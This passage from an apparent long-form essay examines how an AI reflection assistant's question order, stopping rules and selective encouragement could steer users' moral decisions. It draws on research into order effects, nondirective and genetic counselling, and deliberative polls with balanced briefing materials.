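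A conversation also involves many choices about order. If each of five such choices had an independent one-in-five chance of deciding her answer, the chance that at least one did would be about two in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Demaree-Cotton considers this worry and replies that nobody knows whether such effects are independent, and that they might just as well cancel out.

The 20% matters more than the 80% for the argument about assistants, because the second premise (influence) requires only that some undecided people be swayed. The woman's personal stake in what she eats should make her steadier than someone judging a trolley problem, but she lacks the strong attitude that would protect her most from being swayed.

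### Why an ideal reasoner would be immune

Order should make no difference to someone who reasons perfectly from evidence. Suppose the woman wants to know whether she would decide to give up chicken if she thought about everything that matters to her. She starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1. Then she thinks about the barns and is very upset, a reaction that is three times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. Statisticians call this number, 3, the likelihood ratio of the evidence. She also thinks about refusing her mother's roast chicken and is upset by that too. This reaction is half as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no, so its likelihood ratio is 1/2.

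Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, she multiplies her odds by each ratio. After the barns, her odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. After the roast, they are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the roast comes first, her odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%, and the barns then raise them to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The midway probabilities differ, but the final one is the same because 3 × 1/2 equals 1/2 × 3.

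The result holds even if the two reactions are correlated. If people who mind about barns tend to mind less about roasts, the ratio for each reaction depends on whether she has had the other. Both orders still lead to the same odds, because in each the two ratios multiply to the ratio for having both reactions.

It does require her to have the same reactions in either order. If thinking about barns first makes the thought of her mother's table less painful, the two orders give her different evidence, so she could reason perfectly in both cases and reach different conclusions. She might also treat the order itself as evidence of what matters, much as some employees treated the savings default as advice.

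Another judge follows a rule that sounds reasonable, which is to move halfway toward each new consideration. Her view can be placed on a scale where 0 is undecided, +1 is a clear case for giving up meat and −1 is a clear case for continuing to eat it. She starts at 0. If she hears the +1 consideration first, she moves to +0.5, and the −1 consideration then moves her to −0.25. If she hears them in the reverse order, she moves to −0.5 and then to +0.25. The same two considerations lead her to opposite conclusions, depending on which she hears first.

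Her rule gives too much weight to whatever she heard last. The latest consideration counts for a half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on, so with ten considerations the last counts 512 times as much as the first. The size of the effect depends on how far she moves each time. If she moved a tenth of the way instead of halfway, the two orders would leave her at −0.01 and +0.01, which are almost the same.

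Real people differ somewhat from this judge. In the trolley experiments, the earlier case affected how people saw the later one, whereas she lets the later consideration displace the earlier one. But reasoning can depend on order without being careless or emotional, because an open-minded person who remembers her own reasons poorly will also be swayed by order.

### Errors, or several places to end up

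If order effects are errors, a good assistant should correct them, and the conclusion the woman would reach without them could serve as a baseline, contrary to the third premise (no baseline). If she could reach any of several conclusions and be content with it, there is no such baseline, and the order of the questions helps determine which one she reaches.

The case for calling them errors is that whether pulling a switch is as bad as pushing a man cannot depend on which of the two a questionnaire mentions first. A person who answers differently in the two orders is therefore wrong in at least one of them, and she would probably admit it if she saw both answers.

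Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, gives a reason to doubt that these answers come from a wandering mind. Psychologists once thought that a dirty desk or a hot drink could alter people's moral judgements, but those findings have mostly failed to replicate, while effects of wording have held up well. Knobe suggests that people have several stable intuitions that contradict each other, and that a wording that mentions lives saved brings out a different one from a wording that mentions deaths. Knobe discusses wording, but the idea also fits the order of questions. The woman may firmly believe both that nobody should treat an animal like that and that refusing her mother's food would be unkind. The assistant's first question then determines which belief she starts from, but neither belief is a mistake produced by the order.

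People resolve such a contradiction in different ways. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2016), when people judged the switch and the trapdoor separately, most would pull the switch but not drop the man, which makes sense if intending a death is worse than merely foreseeing one. When they judged the cases together, people tended to abandon that distinction, some choosing to save the larger number in both cases and others to do no harm in either. Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that considering cases side by side may polarise people. Both groups made their views consistent, so they could not have chosen between the two answers on consistency alone.

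Nobody has followed people through months of reflection begun from different questions, so the usual reply, that enough reflection would remove order effects, has not been tested directly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments are some evidence against it, since order affected the judgments of philosophers, many of whom had thought about these cases for years. This evidence is not conclusive, because a person can teach the trolley problem every year without settling her own view of it. The people who had to wait before answering are poor evidence either way, since they spent a minute or two on each case.

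In these models, whether more reflection removes the effect of question order depends on how the judge updates her view. If the judge who moves halfway toward each new consideration keeps hearing +1 and −1 in alternation, her view settles into a swing between +1/3 and −1/3, and her verdict always depends on which she heard last. For a judge who keeps a running average of everything she has heard, the effect fades, because each new consideration moves her less than the one before. A third judge starts at 0 and counts any consideration against her current leaning at half its value. If she hears +1 and then −1, she ends at +0.5, and in the other order at −0.5. Each repetition of the pair moves her another half point in the same direction, so for her more reflection increases the effect of the first question.

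Which judge a person resembles probably varies with the subject. Order effects that appear within a few minutes look mostly like errors of attention, which a written list of the points discussed so far would help to correct. Effects that lasted after the woman had considered all ten points, slept on them and looked back at both orders would be better evidence that she could have reached more than one conclusion. She may also never get that far, because she will be making decisions in the meantime. Somebody who gives up chicken in March, and by June has learned to cook lentils and told her mother about the change, will see the remaining considerations differently.

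### When to stop

*PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) studies consultations at a hospital in Taiwan where people decide in advance which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. A social worker told the researchers about someone who had said nothing during the consultation and chosen to receive every treatment. The relatives were shocked and kept asking questions afterwards until they learned that the person wanted to die with dignity. The person then changed the decision and had to sign the document again.

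The conclusion depended on when the questions stopped, because an hour after the consultation it had reversed. The relatives kept asking because the first answer surprised them. If the person had refused every treatment, as the relatives apparently expected, they might have asked nothing more, and nobody would have learned whether further questions would have changed that decision too.

We can isolate the effect of stopping with a simple model. Suppose each question is neutral, equally likely to move the woman one step towards giving up meat (+1) or one step towards carrying on (−1). She starts at 0. The assistant stops as soon as she reaches +1, but otherwise keeps asking until she reaches −3. She will end at +1 in three conversations out of four.

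This is because fair steps cannot change her average position, which stays at 0 wherever the assistant stops. If *p* is the chance of ending at +1, then *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3) = 0, so *p* is three quarters. In general, if the assistant stops at +*a* or −*b*, the chance of ending at +*a* is *b*/(*a* + *b*).

| The assistant stops at | Chance that she ends up leaning towards giving up meat | Average number of questions |
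|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 50% | 1 |
| +1 or −3 | 75% | 3 |
| +1 or −9 | 90% | 9 |
| +3 or −1 | 25% | 3 |

The assistant steers people entirely through its rule for ending the conversation, so somebody checking it for bias could read every question it ever asked and find nothing wrong. The people it has steered may not notice either, because each of them had a fair conversation that ended when she seemed to have made up her mind.

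Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. A researcher testing for an effect that does not exist has a 5% chance of getting a significant result, by the usual standard, if she decides in advance how much data to collect. If she checks her results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, her chance rises to about 14%. With no limit on the number of checks, she would be certain to get a significant result eventually. This is why researchers set the stopping rules for medical trials before the trials begin.

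The order of questions does not affect an ideal reasoner, but she is only partly protected against the assistant's choice of when to stop. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that she should give up meat, and the assistant stops when she reaches 60% or 20%. If her confidence always lands exactly on one of those levels, she will finish at 60% three times in four, for the same reason as before. Her 60% is the right level of confidence for what she has heard, and she knows that it is only a slight leaning. The harm comes when she or the assistant treats it as a settled conclusion, for instance by ending the conversation with meatless recipes.

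People also have their own rules for when to stop, and these tend to favour conclusions they like. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, students tested their own saliva with a strip of paper that supposedly detected a medical condition. It was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who believed this was bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished than those who believed it was good news, and they were more likely to repeat it. Someone who wants to keep eating meat may likewise end her reflection at the first decent reason to continue, but ask for several reasons before she agrees to give it up.

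An assistant that ends the conversation when the user seems satisfied favors whichever answer satisfies her more easily. If one answer satisfies her three times as easily as the other, the conversation ends on that answer three times in four. This happens even though the policy looks like the most respectful one, since she decides when she has had enough. Most chatbots do not formally end conversations, but users are more likely to leave after a reply that sounds complete than after one that closes with another question.

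PreCare, the planning website that Hsu and colleagues built, used a different rule. Its assistant scored each answer for relevance, appropriateness and content, and asked a follow-up question when the score was low. The rule ignores which treatments a person prefers, which makes it a clear improvement on using satisfaction as the test. But it may still favour people who have often put their views into words. A user who could only say that Sundays would not be the same would face more questions than one with a tidy argument about animals.

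The end of the process was also unclear to users. Twelve people tried the website with and without its AI assistants, and two preferred it without them. One liked seeing all the questions at once, which gave her a sense of the whole process. The other said that the assistants made her want to answer quickly, leaving less time to think. Hsu and colleagues concluded that users may not know the goal of a conversation, because it is written in instructions that only the model receives. They proposed telling people the goal and the end point, perhaps with a progress bar. The evidence is only two people's comments, but the suggestion would be easy to carry out. In an earlier test of the site, one person found the process too long but never used the skip button, because "I feel bad not responding when the website has already answered me". Evidently, giving people the option to stop doesn't always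 make them feel free to use it.

### What the remedies cost

Choosing the order at random removes bias only on average. In a large group of judges who move halfway, half would end at −0.25 and half at +0.25. Their average would be 0, but no individual would end there. Random order also makes the conversation less coherent.

The assistant could ask its questions twice, in different orders. If the user reaches the same view both times, she has a reason to trust it, and if she does not, the assistant can tell her so. There is some evidence that asking twice helps. In their second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked people to choose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, describing the results as either lives saved or deaths. Of the philosophers who saw the deaths version first, 79% chose the risky response, compared with 32% of those who saw the lives-saved version first.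 When people then saw a similar disaster with the opposite wording, their choices moved closer to an even split.

The second round, however, starts where the first ended. The judge who moved halfway and ended the first round at −0.25 would end a second round in the opposite order at about +0.19. Showing her both results would reveal that she has no settled view, but relying on the second would replace one order effect with another. A real person would remember her first answers and might repeat them to seem consistent. The conversation would also take twice as long, and some of PreCare's users already thought 28 to 62 minutes was a little too long. A user whose two answers disagreed would still have to decide what to eat.

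Showing all the questions at once lets the user see how much there is to cover, though somebody still has to write and order the list. Barak-Corren and Bazerman found that comparing things side by side also changes what people decide. They describe earlier research in which people considered two job offers. One paid them and similar colleagues $75,000 each, and the other paid them $85,000 and their colleagues $95,000. People who saw one offer at a time tended to rate the equal one more highly, but people who saw both preferred the one that paid them more. Barak-Corren and Bazerman think that seeing options together makes people look for a principle they can state and defend. That may be an improvement, but it would put a user's attachment to her mother's cooking at a disadvantage next to a figure for carbon emissions. Someone who distrusts explicit principles in family matters would have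 reason to object.

Announcing the stopping rule beforehand is the closest equivalent to what medical trials do. An assistant could say at the start that it will ask seven questions and then stop, wherever the user has got to. In the model with fair steps, any odd number of questions gives someone who starts at 0 an even chance of ending on either side. The announcement also lets the user notice if the assistant breaks its own rule. But a fixed number would have stopped the questions too early for the patient in Taiwan, whose real wish came out only when the relatives went on asking, and it would make an assistant keep questioning someone who had become upset. Exceptions for such cases bring back some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove. A good compromise would be for the assistant to announce a number, let the user extend the conversation, and remind her at the end that she could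 equally well have been asked to go on if she had reached the other conclusion.

Even an announced rule involves a choice about how to treat her starting point. Suppose she comes to the conversation at −2, after years of eating meat most days, and the assistant stops when she reaches +3 or −3. Both conclusions then require equally strong conviction, but she has only one chance in six of ending at +3. If the assistant stops at +1 or −5 instead, she is equally likely to reach either conclusion, but a slight leaning is enough to change her diet, while she needs a very firm conviction to keep it. A vegan would object that the first rule gives her habits a head start, and her mother would defend it because those habits are part of who she is.

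## Nondirective counselling and how counsellors still steer

Counsellors had to decide what to ask next and when to stop long before anyone built a reflection assistant. Since the 1940s, some have tried to leave those decisions to the client, an approach they called nondirective counselling. Directiveness means leading a client towards a choice by advice, evaluation or selective encouragement. Attempts to avoid it are probably the longest trial of whether one person can help another with a personal decision without influencing it.

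### Rogers and the client's hour

The American psychologist Carl Rogers developed the nondirective approach for psychotherapy. Rogers (1946), in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, told counsellors to accept whatever a client expressed without approving or disapproving of it, and to give up advice, persuasion, suggestion, interpretation and reassurance. He also told them to stop asking questions, so Lara's SocrAI, which does little besides ask questions, would not meet his standard. The client chose which subjects to explore and how deeply, and decided when the therapy was over.

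Nondirective counselling is a more serious attempt to escape the first premise (selection) than any Socratic design, because the counsellor raises no subjects. The counsellor mainly reflects the client's feelings back in clearer words, but this also involves selecting. Suppose the woman deciding about meat says that she loves Sundays at her mother's, but that a lorry full of pigs passed her last week and she felt sick. A counsellor could reply that the lorry upset her, or that those Sundays mean a lot to her. Both replies are accurate, and she will probably go on talking about whichever feeling she hears repeated. A counsellor who repeats both still has to put one last. A trainee whom Rogers quotes also counted it as a mistake to reflect the content of a remark instead of the feeling in it. Under that rule, her affection and disgust would get more attention than practical matters such as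 the cost of food.

Rogers did not expect the results to be neutral either. He predicted that clients would choose behaviour that was more mature and "more in harmony with social needs of others", because he thought people had a strong drive in that direction. He believed the counsellor only released this drive. Mill's Calvinist, who distrusts self-will, would reply that the method itself steers clients by teaching them to trust what they find in themselves.

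Looking back at two published cases, one of his own and one of a colleague's, Rogers noticed "vestiges of subtle directiveness" that he believed newer practice had dropped. Twenty years later the psychologist Charles Truax analysed transcripts of Rogers's own sessions. *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, 2012) reports that Truax found Rogers encouraged certain kinds of statement more than others, although Rogers was unaware of it and denied it. The finding does not establish how much this influenced his clients. Still, Rogers had designed the method and had warned others about this fault, so good intentions and training evidently do not prevent it. Rogers later conceded that nobody can be totally nondirective.

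### Why encouragement matters

William Miller developed motivational interviewing, which deliberately uses selective encouragement to help people change habits such as heavy drinking. The counsellor is as warm and accepting as Rogers recommended, but asks about the client's own reasons for changing (which practitioners call "change talk"), follows them up, and includes them in summaries. Miller cites research on cognitive dissonance and self-perception to explain why this works. People who argue for a position on something that matters to them tend to move towards it, provided they do not feel pushed. A counsellor who meant to stay neutral but showed more interest in one side would start the same process by accident.

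Researchers have tested the first step by coding what clients say immediately after each thing the counsellor says. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* covers 66 sessions with schizophrenia patients about whether to take their medication. When the therapist asked about not taking it, 58% of the patients' next statements leaned against medication and 8% leaned in favour. When the therapist asked about both sides at once, 36% leaned in favour, 19% leaned against and the rest were neutral. Evenly worded questions were therefore followed by nearly twice as many statements for medication as against it. The patients may already have favoured medication, or may have sensed which answer the therapist hoped for.

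Warmth alone had much less effect. In *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, clients with drug or alcohol problems argued for change mainly after questions and reflections about changing, and against it mainly after those about staying the same. After the kind of supportive remarks the method recommends, they argued for change 44 times, compared with 43 expected by chance. Both studies involve unusual groups of clients and measure only the next thing a person says, but they suggest that a friendly manner is a poor guide to whether a conversation is steering someone.

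### Genetic counselling after eugenics

Genetic counsellors adopted nondirectiveness as their professional ethic. They explain what a test or a family history means, often to people deciding whether to have a child or continue a pregnancy. In the first half of the twentieth century, eugenic programmes in Europe and the United States tried to decide who should have children. According to the textbook *A Guide to Genetic Counseling*, revulsion at these abuses led most geneticists to stop advising families for at least a decade, and that revulsion remains central to the nondirective approach. The American geneticist Sheldon Reed introduced the term "genetic counselling" in 1947 to replace older terms such as "genetic hygiene".

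Eichinger, Elger and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland*, mention other motives, including the growing recognition of women's rights and a wish to get away from doctors deciding for their patients. They date the norm to the end of the 1960s in the United States and to the 1980s internationally. Wolff and Jung (1995), in *Nondirectiveness and Genetic Counseling*, observe that it also helped defend the profession against the charge of eugenics, which gave counsellors a reason to profess it whether or not they practised it.

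Not every country adopted nondirective counselling. Dryla (2015) describes "information-guidance" counselling in Hungary, in which counsellors gave parents the facts and then an unambiguous recommendation about whether to have a child. The advantage was that everybody could see what the counsellor thought.

The norm of nondirective counselling has two elements, which Chańska and Grunt-Mejer (2022), in *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, take from the World Health Organization. The counsellor gives accurate, full and unbiased information, and offers an understanding relationship that helps people work towards their own decisions. The two can conflict. A frightened couple who hear everything about a rare condition may be less able to decide than a couple who hear only the main points, but in the second case the counsellor has chosen what the couple hear.

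### What the transcripts contained

The best-known test of whether counsellors kept to the nondirective norm is a 1997 British study by Susan Michie and colleagues, who studied transcripts of 131 consultations held by 11 counsellors. They defined directiveness as advice, evaluations of what the client did, thought or felt, and selective reinforcement, meaning encouragement of some of those things and not others. The average consultation contained 5.8 statements of advice, 5.8 evaluative statements and 1.7 reinforcing ones, or about 13 in all.

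The researchers also questioned the clients and counsellors. Times Higher Education reported that half of the clients who faced a decision felt steered by their counsellor, and that none of the 11 counsellors described their own style as "not at all" directive. These answers and the transcripts both indicate that the counselling was not consistently nondirective. They may not identify the same consultations as directive, because a client can feel steered by a counsellor who gave little advice, or miss encouragement that a reader of the transcript would notice. The low count for reinforcement is also hard to interpret. Reinforcement is the subtlest of the three and the easiest for a reader to miss, because an encouraging reply is selective only by comparison with replies elsewhere in the conversation.

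*The standard of neutrality during genetic counseling* (1997), by van Zuuren and colleagues, examined 30 Dutch counselling sessions. Eichinger and colleagues think that studies from that year have limited value today, because genetic tests now lead to treatment much more often, and a counsellor has more reason to recommend a test that could save a child's life.

### What geneticists say now

More recent studies mostly rely on what geneticists report about themselves. In 2016, Chańska and Grunt-Mejer surveyed 35 clinical geneticists, almost a third of those in Poland. Twenty-five called nondirectiveness very important and nine called it important, but the group agreed much less about what it meant. Given six examples of things a counsellor might do, they did not unanimously call any of them directive. Thirty considered it directive to tell a patient not to end her pregnancy, but only 23 thought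 the same of giving her an overly optimistic or pessimistic picture of the diagnosis. Only two of the 31 who wrote their own definition mentioned the second element of the norm, supporting the patient in her decision.

Polish geneticists could also influence a decision without saying anything about it. The law at the time allowed abortion for severe fetal conditions, but only with a medical certificate, which a geneticist could issue when the diagnosis came from a genetic test. Many doctors thought it was up to them to judge how severe a condition was.

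Counsellors in different countries can steer clients in different directions. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer describe earlier research in which German counsellors leaned towards advising against abortion, while Portuguese counsellors tended to propose it. Lapses from nondirectiveness caused only by carelessness should roughly cancel out, so a consistent difference between countries suggests that counsellors who profess the same norm pass on the assumptions of the people around them.

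German and Swiss law requires nondirective counselling before prenatal tests and tests that predict disease in healthy people. Eichinger and colleagues interviewed 20 geneticists from the two countries, mainly about sequencing children's genomes. The interview guide did not ask about nondirectiveness, but 18 of the 20 brought it up and discussed it in detail. For some, it meant giving neutral information and leaving the decision to the family. Others thought they could say what they would do themselves, as long as they accepted that the family might decide differently. Still others thought it allowed them to make recommendations and even steer parents to the right decision. One said that the clinic "offers" a test and never calls it "indicated", then added that it sometimes offers a test a bit more strongly.

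Many of the geneticists thought that complete nondirectiveness was impossible, and one called it an "abstract goal". They said that counsellors reveal their opinions through the information they select, the words they choose, and their facial expressions and gestures. Others thought complete nondirectiveness undesirable, because parents feel abandoned when they have to make a terrible decision alone. Only 20 of the 49 geneticists approached agreed to take part, so these views may not be typical.

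In *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) observed and evaluated a two-day counselling course attended by 59 medical staff in Shanghai. In the role-plays, participants wanted guidance when they played the patient but were reluctant to give it when they played the doctor. Some admitted that in their own clinics they told parents outright that it would be better not to raise a child with Down syndrome, because Chinese families with disabled children received too little help. Their reason concerned the family's welfare, and a counsellor who kept quiet might have left parents unprepared. But the advice also treats the lack of support as fixed, when disabled people and their families might think the state ought to change it.

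In one role-play, the doctor gave no advice. The patient was a Muslim woman whose fetus had Wolf-Hirschhorn syndrome, a serious chromosomal disorder. The doctor assumed her religion would rule out abortion, so he gave her the diagnosis and comforted her but left out the details. She had wanted to hear more and to talk about her faith.

### Restraint or support

Counsellors have responded to this record in two ways. Some keep the norm as an ideal of restraint that even a good counsellor never fully reaches. Several of the German and Swiss geneticists took this view, accepting that they could not be neutral about a decision but trying not to show it.

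Miller advises that when counsellors should not influence a decision, such as whether to have children, they should go through the advantages and disadvantages of each option and give both sides equal attention in their questions, requests to elaborate, encouragement and summaries. Miller calls this deliberate neutrality "equipoise". *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* similarly distinguishes persuasive conversations from those about decisions that depend on the patient's preferences, and recommends doing less to draw out arguments for change in the second kind.

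This is good advice for a counsellor who wants a neutral aim, and it comes close to treating both sides equally, but it does not guarantee a neutral effect. In four experiments, people who were still deciding whether to pursue a goal became less committed after considering the good and bad consequences, while people who had already decided became more committed. In a trial with 509 heavy-drinking students, motivational interviewing alone reduced their drinking, but adding a balanced review of pros and cons removed the benefit. The researchers thought the exercise had reminded students what they liked about drinking. For the woman who eats meat most days and is thinking of stopping, a perfectly balanced list might therefore favour carrying on.

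Miller does not recommend equipoise for every decision. He would steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, and he is inclined to steer a drunk driver because the driver endangers other people. He borrows a test from his colleague Terri Moyers, who asks whether a hard-working waitress, whose taxes help to pay the counsellor's salary, would accept the counsellor having no opinion. The test is sensible for drunk driving but gives no clear answer about meat. Someone who thinks that animals have claims on us will put the meat-eater with the driver, because eating meat harms others. Her mother will say that dinner is a private matter, like having children. A counsellor has to take a position on whether eating meat is a private matter, at least provisionally, before deciding to stay neutral about it.

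The other response redefines the norm or gives it up. The psychologist Seymour Kessler argued in the 1990s that genetic counsellors had confused nondirectiveness with saying as little as possible. For Kessler it meant actively promoting the client's autonomy and ability to direct her own life, which takes skill and may require the counsellor to challenge her. Jon Weil went further in 2003, describing a "post-nondirective era" in which attention to clients' psychological and social needs would become central. Weil, Ormond and colleagues (2006), in *The relationship of nondirectiveness to genetic counseling*, report on a workshop at which counsellors argued over whether nondirectiveness should remain the profession's central ethos. Dryla doubts that the break was that sharp, and cites Weil as someone who rejects nondirectiveness in name while replacing one interpretation of it with another.

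Active support has an advantage, since a client who is too overwhelmed to choose gains little from silence. But a counsellor who promotes autonomy needs some idea of what an autonomous decision looks like. For *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, Doheny, Dimond and colleagues (2026) observed 21 consultations at clinics in England and Wales with 15 patients at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder. The patients were considering a test that would tell them whether they would develop it. The counsellors gave no verdicts, but they kept asking patients to explain and confirm their decisions. After one patient's first appointment, her counsellor sent a letter suggesting that she might think about delaying the test because her mother had died the year before. They had not discussed this. At the next appointment, the counsellor described the meeting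 as a chance to check that she was "still of the same mind".

The questions were kind and arguably wise, and they did not put many patients off, since 14 of the 15 went on to have the test. But patients needed the clinic's support to get the test, so they had a reason to give the answers the clinic wanted. A patient who wants the test for her children's sake, for example, may learn to say that she wants it for herself. Doheny and colleagues think such counselling can hinder authentic decisions and undervalue reasons that come from a patient's family and social life.

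Counsellors also steer people by choosing which decisions to check. The British counsellors checked patients who wanted the test. A Swiss geneticist in Eichinger and colleagues' study described challenging people when they said no. Each practice makes the answer being checked harder to give, and an assistant does the same if it asks a follow-up question only after "I'll keep eating meat".

### From counsellors to assistants

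This record does not prove that a nondirective assistant is impossible. Michie and colleagues studied only 11 counsellors, and even if all of them steered their clients, that would not prove that nobody can avoid it. Some causes of steering also apply only to people. A text assistant has no facial expressions to control, and it has time for the explanations that one German geneticist said nobody pays for. But any assistant must still select information and choose words, and both can steer people.

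An assistant can also still encourage selectively. Suppose it asks the woman to say more after six out of ten remarks against eating meat, but after only four out of ten in favour. It gives no advice and never evaluates what she says. But she spends more of the conversation building the case against meat in her own words, and Miller's research suggests that this will shift her view. She could not detect the bias, because a difference of six to four in a single conversation could easily be chance. Across a thousand such conversations, the totals would be about 6,000 and 4,000, a difference too large to be chance.

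A company can check its assistant for this kind of steering far more easily than Truax could check Rogers. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* applies software to counsellors' chats at the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Earlier research there had found that counsellors used motivational interviewing techniques consistently but did not draw out enough arguments for change, which they would have struggled to notice in their own conversations. An assistant's designers could code its conversations in the same way. They could also rerun a conversation with the user's leaning reversed and compare the follow-up questions, which nobody can do with a human counsellor and a real client. These checks are worth doing because chatbots instructed only to help have shifted people's values in experiments.

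An audit of this kind finds only what its coding rules count as directive. About a third of the Polish geneticists would not have counted a slanted account of a diagnosis as directive. The doctor in the Shanghai role-play assumed what his patient would decide and told her less as a result, yet his transcript might have contained no advice, evaluation or selective praise. To detect the omission, an auditor would need a list of what a patient in her position ought to hear, and a Catholic hospital and a disability rights group would write different lists.

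## Balanced briefing materials in deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

The Catholic hospital and the disability rights group could also together write one list that both accept. Organisers of deliberative polls have worked this way since the 1990s. They get people who disagree about a policy to agree on a document that sets out the arguments, then give it to citizens who are about to discuss the policy. The citizens' opinions often change a good deal, so the polls show how an agreed selection of facts and arguments affects people.

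### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Conventional polls record opinions on subjects people may never have thought about. Fishkin wanted to know what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider a subject properly. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports over 150 such polls in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions.

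Eight electricity companies held deliberative polls in and around Texas between 1996 and 1998. The state regulator required them to take customers' preferences into account, but most customers had no settled views about power stations. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes the procedure. Interviewers telephoned a random sample, usually 800 to 1,500 people, asked for their opinions, and invited them to a weekend of discussion. Those who accepted received a briefing document beforehand. At the weekend, the organisers divided them at random into groups of 12 to 20, each with a trained moderator. The groups discussed the issues and drew up questions to put to panels of experts with competing interests. At the end, everyone answered the interviewers' questions again. The result was the difference between the two sets of answers, and participants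 did not have to reach agreement.

Across the eight polls, the share of people willing to pay extra for purposes such as wind and solar power rose from 52% to 84%. Companies then invested heavily in West Texas wind power, which Luskin and colleagues attribute directly to the polls. The samples were less impressive, since only about 8% of the people the interviewers tried to reach attended a weekend. Attendees had started with much the same policy views as people who were interviewed and stayed home, but this comparison excludes the more than half of the original sample who were never interviewed.

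### How opponents write one briefing

The briefing for each Texas poll was written by a committee whose members represented consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users, among others. Every committee produced a document that all its members accepted as fair and balanced. For America in One Room, a 2019 poll on the issues in the coming presidential election, an advisory committee and policy experts from both main parties vetted the arguments for and against nearly 50 proposals. The text avoided words that might remind readers of their party. For a 2023 event on online misinformation, the physicist and Nobel laureate Saul Perlmutter chaired the briefing committee, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy Lab to Demonstrate Deliberative Polling® Method*.

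Balance here is a procedure. A briefing is balanced if opponents agree that it represents each of them fairly. This needs no neutral author, because each side looks after its own arguments and objects when the other gets a fact wrong. (Jonathan Stray's proposed test for AI answers, that each side should approve of them about equally, rests on a related idea.)

The procedure also improves on simply giving each side the same number of arguments. A designer who picks any two considerations from each side of the question about meat might set the barns and slaughter against recipes and the price of substitutes, which in the earlier example tilts the woman by 9 to 3. A farmers' union would refuse to sign off on that selection and would insist on its strongest points. If the materials included the two strongest considerations on each side, she would face 9 against 9.

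But the union does not know her, and a briefing for the general public would not mention her mother's roast. The union would probably put forward protein and the pleasure of eating meat, which are worth 7 to her, while the barns and slaughter are still worth 9. The briefing would tilt her slightly towards giving up meat, even though both sides had signed it. It would tilt someone who cares little about animals the other way.

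Unanimity also gives every member a veto, which a determined member can use to influence the wording. For example, the union might object to "crowded barns" and propose "indoor housing". Both phrases are accurate, and the animal charity may accept the change to get the document finished.

Someone asked the organisers of a climate poll how participants could accept that its experts were neutral. In an answer published by the Stanford Woods Institute, the organisers said that the experts and advisory groups were balanced and evidence-based, and that participants consistently rated them very highly. These ratings are good evidence against an obvious slant but weak evidence about omissions, because participants cannot fault a briefing for leaving out an argument they have never heard.

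### What the agreement leaves open

Somebody has to decide who the opponents are before they can approve a briefing. Experts from two parties will notice if the other party slants the material, but they may not notice what both parties ignore. A committee on meat might include farmers, doctors and animal charities but have nobody to speak for the Jain student, or for a hunter who thinks shooting wild deer does less harm than growing lentils. Adding members helps, but it makes unanimous approval harder to reach.

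In 2021, 962 Americans took part in a deliberative poll on climate and energy with balanced briefings and panels. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that their average opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. The changes did not all follow party lines, since Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants. A one-sided result does not prove that the briefing was biased, and one good explanation is that the arguments for action were better.

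The list of proposals may also have contributed. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reprints 12 of the poll's proposals, all of which call for cutting fossil fuels or expanding an alternative to them. Someone who spends a weekend weighing a dozen ways to act may come to see action as the normal course. Organisers could instead have asked about a dozen ways to adapt to a warmer climate, with equally balanced arguments for and against each.

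It can also matter whom the questions are about. In 2007, a random sample of residents of Sofia discussed policy towards the Roma, a minority in Bulgaria. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that support for closing Roma schools and busing the children elsewhere rose from 42% to 66%. Many participants may have meant this as integration, since support for separate Roma neighbourhoods fell by half. But a random sample of a city contains few members of a small minority, so the poll mostly recorded what other residents thought should be done about the Roma.

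The first three Texas polls also affected opinions on electricity deregulation, though the briefings, experts and group discussions barely mentioned it. Support for competition between electricity companies fell in all three, and in the poll with the largest change it fell from 0.58 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the time of the other five polls, deregulation had become a political issue, and the briefings and experts dealt with it directly. Support then rose in some polls and fell in others, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance.

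The comparison is rough because the two sets of polls took place in different areas and used different questions. But it suggests that people update their views on a neglected subject from what they have just learned about related ones, much as Lyu and colleagues' participants changed their minds about policies they had never discussed. Including both sides of the neglected subject in the briefing may prevent this, but only if the committee thinks to do so.

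### Who sets the question for a citizens' assembly

Members of a citizens' assembly, usually chosen by lot, also learn about a topic, hear from experts and discuss it. But they end by writing recommendations together, and because these have to answer the assembly's question, whoever sets that question has a lot of influence.

In 2016, Ireland's parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, to consider several matters, starting with the constitutional amendment that made abortion illegal in almost all cases. An expert group advised on the programme, and campaigners from both sides addressed the members. The members could recommend keeping the amendment, changing it or removing it. A majority favoured making abortion legal, and voters repealed the amendment in 2018. Campaigners against abortion complained that the choice of speakers had favoured the other side.

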